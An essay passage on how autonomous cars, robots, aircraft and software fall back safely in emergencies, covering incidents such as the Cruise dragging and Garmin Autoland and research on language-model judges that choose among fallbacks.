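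The car can count the traffic, and its operator can estimate the wait, but the car's own crash rate is harder to determine. If the car has lost one side camera, engineers may have measured in advance how well it drives without that camera. But if it slowed down because it could not interpret the scene, nobody has measured its crash rate in that situation, and whatever it failed to interpret may lie between the car and the exit.

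### On the tracks

Railway signals protect a stopped train, but an ordinary track circuit can't detect a car stopped on the tracks, because rubber tyres don't connect the rails as a train's wheels do. The train driver may not be able to stop in time either, since a passenger train at 79 mph that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs more than 600 metres to stop.

A tram is slower and its driver can often stop within sight of an obstacle, which may be why an incident in Phoenix did no harm. At about 9 a.m. on 7 January 2026, an employee of the transit operator Valley Metro saw a Waymo on the northbound light rail tracks, according to InsideEVs. Boston 25 News' *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle* reports that the car had stopped on the tracks with a passenger inside and a train approaching. The passenger got out, and the car then drove along the tracks near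 another train. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1541* mentions no collision or injury. The area was under construction and the light rail line was less than a year old, so an outdated map is one possible cause, but Waymo had not explained the car's behaviour when SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* appeared.

The car should have left the tracks sideways, by the shortest drivable route, instead of staying where it was or following them. A car that has to move 8 metres to get clear, and accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs a little over three seconds. Engineers could write this as a rule, but the car can follow it only if its map or cameras show where the tracks are.

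The rule also needs exceptions to other rules. Wilson (2026) reports in *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* that in March a Waymo in Austin stopped between the tracks and a crossing arm. Software normally treats a lowered arm as an obstacle, but rail safety campaigns tell drivers caught between the gates to drive through them, since the arms are made to give way. The empty Waymo that reversed through a gate in San Diego in November may therefore have been right to do so, even though stopping there was a mistake.

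A rule about where to drive doesn't help a machine that can't move. On 15 January 2026, a Brightline passenger train destroyed a Coco delivery robot on a crossing in Miami. A witness said the robot had stood there for about 15 minutes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026). NDTV's *Watch Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami* reports that Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure" and that a courier had phoned the company, but the train came before anyone acted. Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) reports a similar collision in Fort Lauderdale that Friday, which may be the same event.

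A fifteen-minute wait would have been tolerable on a pavement, but on the crossing someone urgently needed to stop the train, and the robot's owner could not do that directly. American crossings have a blue sign with the railway's emergency number for this purpose. An operator could store the number for every crossing on its robots' routes and call it as soon as a robot stalled there.

The robot was small and nobody was hurt, but Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the National Transportation Safety Board that he could imagine a far more severe collision as autonomous vehicles become more common.

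### An aeroplane that lands itself

Garmin's emergency Autoland system has to find an airport and land there, because an aircraft can't stop in the air. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop carrying two pilots and no passengers, had left Aspen, Colorado, when it suffered a "rapid, uncommanded loss of pressurization" (McMillin, *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*). The thin air at that altitude can make pilots lose consciousness within minutes.

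FLYING's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the problem arose at 23,000 feet and Autoland activated automatically. Both pilots were conscious, but they left it on and monitored it because the flying conditions were complex. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there safely. The Federal Aviation Administration said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

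Autoland doesn't have to determine why the cabin lost pressure or whether the pilots are ill, asleep or just busy, because landing at a suitable airport is a reasonable response in every case. The railway relay also gives one response to many causes, but it only has to cut off permission to proceed, while Autoland has to choose a runway, descend clear of the terrain, touch down and brake.

Autoland's designers could supply that skill in advance because runways are few, well surveyed and listed in a database. Controllers can also keep other traffic away, because Autoland broadcasts its plans by radio. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes the King Air's operator thanking its pilots, the airport and the controllers.

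One landing is weak evidence of reliability. With 95 percent confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5 percent. Stronger evidence is that aviation authorities tested and certified the system, which they could do because landing is a well-defined task. The two pilots could also have taken over, so the landing did not test the system in the situation Garmin built it for, when the pilot can't fly.

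### Robots that fall and work left half done

Pressing the emergency stop on a factory robot arm typically cuts power to its motors and lets spring-loaded brakes lock its joints, so the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot must constantly adjust its balance to stay up, so the same button can make it collapse, perhaps onto the person who pressed it. If a 60-kilogram robot's joints go limp and its body drops 80 centimetres, it lands in about 0.4 seconds with roughly 470 joules of energy, as much as it would have when running at 4 metres per second.

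In 2025, an ISO group was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. These robots can fall if their power is cut, so one solution is for the robot to sit or kneel first. This requires a working battery, working joint sensors and a clear piece of floor, but the robot doesn't have to know why somebody pressed the stop button. A four-legged robot can crouch until its belly touches the ground, which is easier because it can tip further before it falls.

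Some tasks have unsafe intermediate states even when nothing can fall. After a surgeon clamps an artery to repair it, there is limited time before the tissue beyond the clamp starts to die. If a surgical robot freezes at this point, the patient gets worse. The halt is tolerable because a surgical team is in the room and can finish the repair by hand.

Software changes can be just as awkward to interrupt. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still had an old, defective function. When the market opened, that server began sending millions of unwanted orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made them run the old function too. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Leaving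 the change half done was unsafe, and so was reversing it, because the old version was faulty.

Database engineers have made many operations safe to interrupt. A transfer between two bank accounts debits one and credits the other, so a computer failure after the debit but before the credit would make money disappear. To prevent this, the database first records the planned changes in a log. After a failure, it uses the log either to complete the whole transfer or to undo it. This recovery requires no understanding of money. It works because engineers decided beforehand which states count as complete and because the database can still undo every step, whereas a software agent can't undo emails it has already sent to customers.

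### The Cruise dragging

A car that has just hit someone is usually safest staying still, at least until somebody has looked underneath. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco stopped after hitting a person and then moved again. Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned on the case, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes.

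At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was walking across the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then paused in front of the Nissan, which hit her without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Exponent reconstructed what followed, with times measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

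| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, with her underneath |
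| 3.8 | Its traction control reacts because her body is resisting the motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on, after reaching 7.7 mph |

Exponent found that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, though a human driver probably could not have reacted in time. The software had predicted paths consistent with a collision for the Nissan and the pedestrian. But it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's own planned route, so it did not detect that the Nissan might hit her.

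The car dragged the woman because its software recorded a frontal collision as a side collision. For a frontal collision of this kind, the software would have ordered an emergency stop. It rated the side collision as less severe and ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane. The error arose because the software located the impact using the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. By then the woman was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.

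A second error also contributed to the car moving. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so even the response to a side collision should have left it there. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected it as a place to stop. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

Cruise's software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle as a possible person when it chose its response to a collision, so the failure did not come from treating the woman as something harmless. Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a check of the car's components would have found them all in order.

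This exposes a weakness in Cruise's scale of fallbacks, which ran from finishing the trip to stopping quickly in the lane. The car made simpler manoeuvres as it lost the ability to drive, but the scale didn't account for how accurately it perceived the scene. If its components were working but it had misperceived the scene, the car would therefore attempt one of the more complex manoeuvres.

A much cruder check ended the dragging. One rear wheel had turned a different distance from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion, and the car slowed to a stop. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the dragging might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but never tracked them.

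Koopman argues that after any detected collision, a car should wait for remote assistance before it moves. Cruise's assistants were connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started to pull over a twentieth of a second after stopping. He suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic influenced the design. A ten-second pause would have added almost nothing to the obstruction, because a person had just been run over at the intersection.

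Both reports relied on evidence from Cruise, and Exponent's version has many redactions. Koopman worked from the same two documents, so his analysis is not an independent investigation. Still, Exponent's account of the pull-over is unfavorable to its client. It concludes that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

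Cruise made things worse for itself by not pointing out the dragging when it met regulators on 3 October. More than 100 employees already knew about it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video in those meetings, sometimes over a poor connection, and the firm found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 vehicles.

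### Whether a narrow skill is enough

Cruise's pull-over and Garmin's Autoland were both narrow routines that engineers had prepared in advance, but the emergency undermined only Cruise's. Autoland still had a runway and working navigation after the aircraft lost cabin pressure. The pull-over depended on confirming that nobody was under the car, and the collision in San Francisco put a person there, where the car's sensors worked badly.

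A fallback therefore has to work in the conditions that trigger it, which may be much worse than average. Suppose that pulling over causes harm once in 100,000 attempts on ordinary streets, but once in 20 attempts just after the car has hit a pedestrian. If one pull-over in 10,000 follows such a collision, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen pull-overs would include about one of these cases. The overall rate of harm would be only 1.5 in 100,000, so even a much longer test could make pulling over look safe.

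Engineers can respond by adding a rule, such as Koopman's, that the car must not move after a collision until a person has checked. The rule works on most streets, but it could kill the passengers if the car is on a level crossing with a train approaching. It therefore needs an exception, and that exception needs one of its own for when somebody is trapped under the car. Aircraft face fewer of these combinations, partly because controllers keep other aircraft out of the way. Moving a car even 20 feet on a city street after something has gone wrong can require much of what a driver needs to know.

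Narrow skills seem to be enough for landing an aeroplane, making a robot kneel and undoing a database transfer. In each case, engineers know in advance which safe state the system should reach, and most of the likely problems don't prevent it from getting there. A correct map can show a robotaxi where to go to clear a level crossing, but a queue of cars may block the exit.

Operators can also reduce the skill a fallback needs by keeping the machine close to a passively safe state. Careful drivers wait before a level crossing until there is room for their car on the other side. Programmers can split a large change into small ones that each leave the system working. Twin-engine airliners crossing oceans must stay within a set flying time of a suitable airport in case an engine fails. This limit can lengthen the route, and the crew must still be able to land the plane at that airport.

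## Fallbacks that reason about the situation

An automated system can use a fast, shallow detector to flag anything unusual and a slower model with general knowledge, the judge, to determine whether the anomaly matters and which fallback suits it. Until the judge produces a result, the machine has to avoid any move that would rule out a fallback. An airliner's crew can similarly keep an airport within reach while it works out what has gone wrong.

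Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe a system of this kind for drones, called AESOP. Before deployment, an object detector lists what the drone's camera sees in ordinary scenes. A small language model then turns each list into an embedding, a row of numbers chosen so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. In flight, the system does the same for the current scene several times a second and looks for the closest stored embedding. It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings e and e′,

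e · e′ / (|e| |e′|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. The anomaly score is minus the highest cosine it finds, so an ordinary rooftop might score −0.97 and a burning one −0.80. Engineers set the threshold so that 95 percent of ordinary scenes score below it.

A flag triggers the judge, a large language model that receives the drone's task, the list of objects and a numbered list of fallbacks. It outputs 0 if the drone can carry on, or the number of a fallback if it can't. In tests with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground raised a flag, and the judge correctly let the drone land on its usual box. When another drone was standing on that box, the judge chose a second box, and when both boxes were occupied, it chose a holding area.

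The fast stage saves time, and it also spotted anomalies better than the kind of reasoning the judge uses. It correctly classified 94 percent of written descriptions of air taxi scenes as ordinary or unusual, compared with 86 percent for GPT-4. Unlike GPT-4, it had a record of what this aircraft normally encounters.

### Keeping the fallbacks within reach

A fallback that is possible when the judge starts reasoning may no longer be possible by the time it answers. Suppose a car at 35 mph flags something odd 60 metres before a junction, and the judge needs two seconds to choose between stopping short of the junction and driving through to a bay on the far side. If the car holds its speed, it covers 31 metres in that time and has 29 left. A firm stop at 3 metres per second squared takes 41 metres, so the judge may choose a stop that the car can make only by braking much harder.

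If the car instead brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, as soon as the anomaly is flagged, it covers 28 metres during the delay and slows to 28 mph. A firm stop then takes 27 metres, which leaves 5 metres to spare, and the car can still drive through to the bay. If the anomaly turns out to be harmless, the car speeds up again and has lost less than half a second.

AESOP's planner finds such compromises automatically. At each moment it computes a normal path and a path to each of several fallback regions. Let uᵢ(k) be the command at step k on the path to fallback i, and let K be the number of steps the judge may need. The planner requires that

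uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for all fallbacks i and j and every step k before K.

The fallback paths therefore share their first K steps and then branch. After a flag, the drone follows the shared stretch, usually slowing down, then takes the branch the judge chooses.

The researchers simulated 500 flights with a dangerous anomaly and a delay of up to 1.5 seconds. AESOP reached the chosen fallback every time. A planner that kept fallbacks available but did not account for the delay reached it in 23 percent of flights, and one that searched for a path only after the judge had produced its output reached it in 15 percent.

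A theorem explains the perfect score. The drone will reach the chosen fallback within a fixed time if it starts with a fallback within reach, its model of its own motion is accurate, and the judge answers within K steps. Each fallback must also be a region where the drone can remain, such as the ground. The theorem guarantees only that at least one fallback stays within reach, so the judge may have only one option. It also doesn't cover whether the judge chooses well, which Sinha and colleagues list as future work.

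### How often the judge is right, and how soon

They tested the judge's decisions on descriptions of unusual scenes for the air taxi, some dangerous and some harmless. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89 percent of the dangerous scenes and 10 percent of the harmless ones. But in timing tests for the drone, it took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer. They flew the drone with GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds. In the air-taxi test, GPT-3.5 had called for a fallback in 82 percent of the dangerous scenes and 28 percent of the harmless ones.

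A firm stop from 35 mph takes just over five seconds, so a judge that needs 19 seconds would often answer after the car had already stopped. The car would then be making an ordinary halt and asking for help, but from a language model instead of a remote assistant. That could still be an improvement, because if every car in the San Francisco power cut had carried its own judge, none would have had to queue for an answer. But cars that share one model would also make the same mistakes.

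Both GPT models are old now, and newer ones may be faster or more accurate, but some answers will still come late. The researchers allowed 4.3 seconds for the drone, which covered 95 percent of the answers in 500 trial queries, but didn't specify what the drone should do when an answer takes longer. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a vision-language model chooses among numbered manoeuvres for a vessel. If the model times out or gives an answer in the wrong format, the vessel defaults to holding its position and notifying the remote operations centre. A car in traffic has no default that is as reliably harmless. The default also doesn't protect against a wrong answer that arrives on time and in the right format.

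Suppose a detector raises 1,000 flags, 10 of them for real dangers. If a judge with GPT-4's error rates reviewed the flags, the machine would fall back about 108 times instead of 1,000, but it would drive on into about one of the ten dangers. The judge would prevent about 810 needless halts for each danger it dismissed, so it would be worth using only if a dismissed danger was less bad than 810 needless halts. That isn't true if a halt costs $5 and an injury costs $5 million. A judge for cars would have to dismiss far fewer dangers than GPT-4 did.

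The judge also never receives the dangers that the fast stage misses. If the fast stage catches 95 percent of dangers and the judge recognizes 89 percent of those, the system catches 85 percent. A police gap that the object detector lists as "cars, road, lane markings" would raise no flag.

### When the scene misleads the judge too

A judge that works from a list of objects inherits the object detector's mistakes. In the driving simulations of Elhafsi and colleagues, the language model that caught 46 of 50 semantic anomalies also raised false alarms on 22 percent of ordinary observations. The false alarm rate was 46 percent on ordinary drives past traffic lights. A common cause was the detector describing things as "on a billboard" when there was no billboard. When the researchers gave the model correct descriptions, it caught all 50 anomalies and its false alarm rate fell to 8 percent.

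AESOP's fast stage has the same weakness. On those simulated drives, it was 94 percent accurate with a corrected list of objects and at most 70 percent accurate with the real detector's list. Object detectors make many of their mistakes in unfamiliar scenes, so the judge is likely to get its worst information when its advice matters most. Cruise's software, for example, recorded the San Francisco collision as a side impact. A judge given that label but not the side camera's picture of the woman's legs could easily have approved the pull-over.

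Other errors came from the language model itself. It classified one stop sign on a billboard as normal on the grounds that an autonomous vehicle should be able to obey stop signs. In another scene, it flagged a building by the road because the building might block the view. Changing the order of the objects in the two scene descriptions reversed both classifications.

Even a judgment that agrees with common sense may not predict what a particular robot will do. In the experiment with blocks and bowls, the language model flagged 86 percent of the attempts with a misleading object and 16 percent of those with a harmless one, much as a person would. But among the attempts with a misleading object, the arm failed in 113 of the 216 that the model flagged (52 percent) and in 23 of the 34 that it did not flag (68 percent). The flags did not help predict failure, partly because the arm often failed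 for no visible reason, for instance by reaching for empty parts of the table. The model had general knowledge about spatulas and blocks but no information about this arm's weaknesses.

### Reasoning before the emergency

FORTRESS, described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), avoids most of the delay by doing the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. It also finds its own places to stop, whereas AESOP's engineers marked the fallback regions by hand.

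During a normal flight, a vision-language model periodically locates places in the camera image that match a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", which takes about six seconds. Another model takes 4 to 16 seconds to list kinds of danger that might occur in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS stores the results. When a monitor raises a flag, the system checks what is near each point on a possible path, which takes about a hundredth of a second, and plans a route to a stored landing place in 1.3 seconds on average. If every route to that place is unsafe, it tries another.

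The quick check again uses embeddings. It rates a description as unsafe if it is closer to one of the listed dangers than nearly all known safe descriptions are. A ladder passes, for example, but a person on a ladder does not, because that description is too close to "worker injury".

In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS found and flew a safe path to a roof more than 90 percent of the time. Two adapted systems served as comparisons. One, based on AESOP, avoided collisions but ignored what the objects were, so it flew close to fire engines and rooftop parties. The other kept four metres away from every object, dangerous or not, and often found no path.

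They also tested the danger check on synthetic descriptions for a boat and a car, and on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The table gives the average of the share of unsafe descriptions the check caught and the share of safe ones it passed.

| Method | Boat | Car | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
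| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| Asking o3-mini directly | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Asking o4-mini directly | 76% | 86% | 85% |

FORTRESS has the best result on each of the three tests, but with a different embedding model each time. Averaged over the tests, the Voyage embeddings score 86 percent and o3-mini 84, so engineers who had to choose an embedding model beforehand would have gained little accuracy over o3-mini, but a lot of speed, since o3-mini took about three seconds per answer. On the robot's data, the Qwen2 version missed 18 percent of the unsafe descriptions and rejected 2 percent of the safe ones, while o4-mini missed none but rejected 30 percent of the safe ones.

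FORTRESS depends on the idea that most surprises belong to a few general kinds of danger. This is more plausible than listing every surprise, as an operational design domain would have to, because "near human" covers a skydiver as well as a roofer. A police officer holding traffic is harder to cover, because somebody or some model would have to think of that as a kind of danger, and the object detector would have to report the officer. For the fallbacks, engineers still write the general descriptions of where to stop, and Ganai and colleagues leave moving goals, such as merging into another lane, to future work.

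### What newer models change

A judge that receives the camera image directly doesn't depend on a separate object detector. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o still classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal, describing the sign as a useful safety reminder. It flagged a truck carrying a traffic light, but only because the truck was out of line. The images were simulated, which may have contributed to these errors, and GPT-4o is no longer close to the best models.

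Results from October 2026 suggest that some newer models recognize more than their answers show. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested whether two vision-language models, Qwen and Cosmos, could identify when a simulated car's path was unsafe. Unaided, Qwen identified 4.6 percent of the unsafe cases and Cosmos identified 39.1 percent. Those shares rose to 89.6 and 88.4 percent when the researchers trained a score on the models' internal representations, without changing the models, and calibrated it on similar scenes. The score also cut false alarms by 44 and 55 percentage points compared with a version without it.

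These figures are encouraging because they apply to scenarios that were new to the monitor. But the calibration relies on its examples being interchangeable, and successive frames of a drive are not. The tests also left out dangers like the police gap, such as failing to yield or ignoring a signal, because reliable labels for them are hard to get.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds a safety check and a choice of recovery manoeuvres to an existing driving model. In simulation, the check alone prevented many collisions but slightly reduced the share of tasks the car completed, because the car could only fall back conservatively after a plan was rejected. Choosing a better manoeuvre required an accurate account of the scene, and Qwen's output often included things that weren't there or gave different interpretations of the same scene from one moment to the next.

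Some developers have the driving model itself reason about the situation. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 outputs a path and a reason for it, such as changing lanes because the traffic ahead is slow and there is a clear gap. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents monitors that check whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre, the best of which also uses the car's position relative to the lanes. A mismatch is a useful warning sign, and detecting one doesn't require knowing the right action. But if the model outputs "clear gap" as its reason and the car then drives into the gap, it passes the check even if an officer is holding the gap open.

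AESOP and FORTRESS both ran on real drones under controlled conditions. The evidence for cars is weaker because all the tests of judges and recovery manoeuvres for driving used simulators or written descriptions.

### What the hybrid concedes

The strategy was meant to provide safety in unfamiliar situations without the ability to understand them. If a hybrid is safe because its judge understands the scene, its safety depends on that ability, and slowing down or stopping only gives the judge time to use it. Tandon and colleagues, who want cars to recognize officers and follow their instructions, openly accept that passive fallbacks are not enough.

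Defenders of the strategy can reply that choosing among a few vetted fallbacks takes much less understanding than driving through the scene. Take 100 invented scenes in which a car needs a fallback. Stopping in the lane is acceptable in 90 of them, pulling over is acceptable in 85, and at least one of the two is acceptable in 98. Both are then acceptable in 90 + 85 − 98 = 77 scenes, so the choice matters in only 21. If the judge chooses correctly in a share q of those, the car makes an acceptable stop in

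77 + 21q

scenes. Always stopping in the lane gives 90, so the judge is an improvement as soon as q exceeds 13/21, or 62 percent. A judge could manage that with a fairly crude grasp of the scene. Choosing at random gives 87.5, which is worse than always stopping in the lane. *AutoAgent0* reports the same pattern, in that picking manoeuvres at random could do worse than the conservative fallback.

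This is a good but incomplete reply. The judge has to understand something, but its task is small, and the planner can guarantee that the car can carry out whatever the judge chooses. The main doubt is about q, because the 21 scenes where the choice matters probably include the most confusing ones, such as a person trapped under the car. Tests on ordinary scenes would then make the judge look better than it is.

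The reply doesn't cover cases where the judge decides that the machine can carry on. To dismiss a flag, the judge has to establish that the normal plan is safe in a scene that is new to the machine, which takes nearly as much understanding as driving through it. Engineers could let the judge choose only among fallbacks, but then every false alarm would again interrupt the trip, as the keyboard on the ground would have interrupted the drone's landing.
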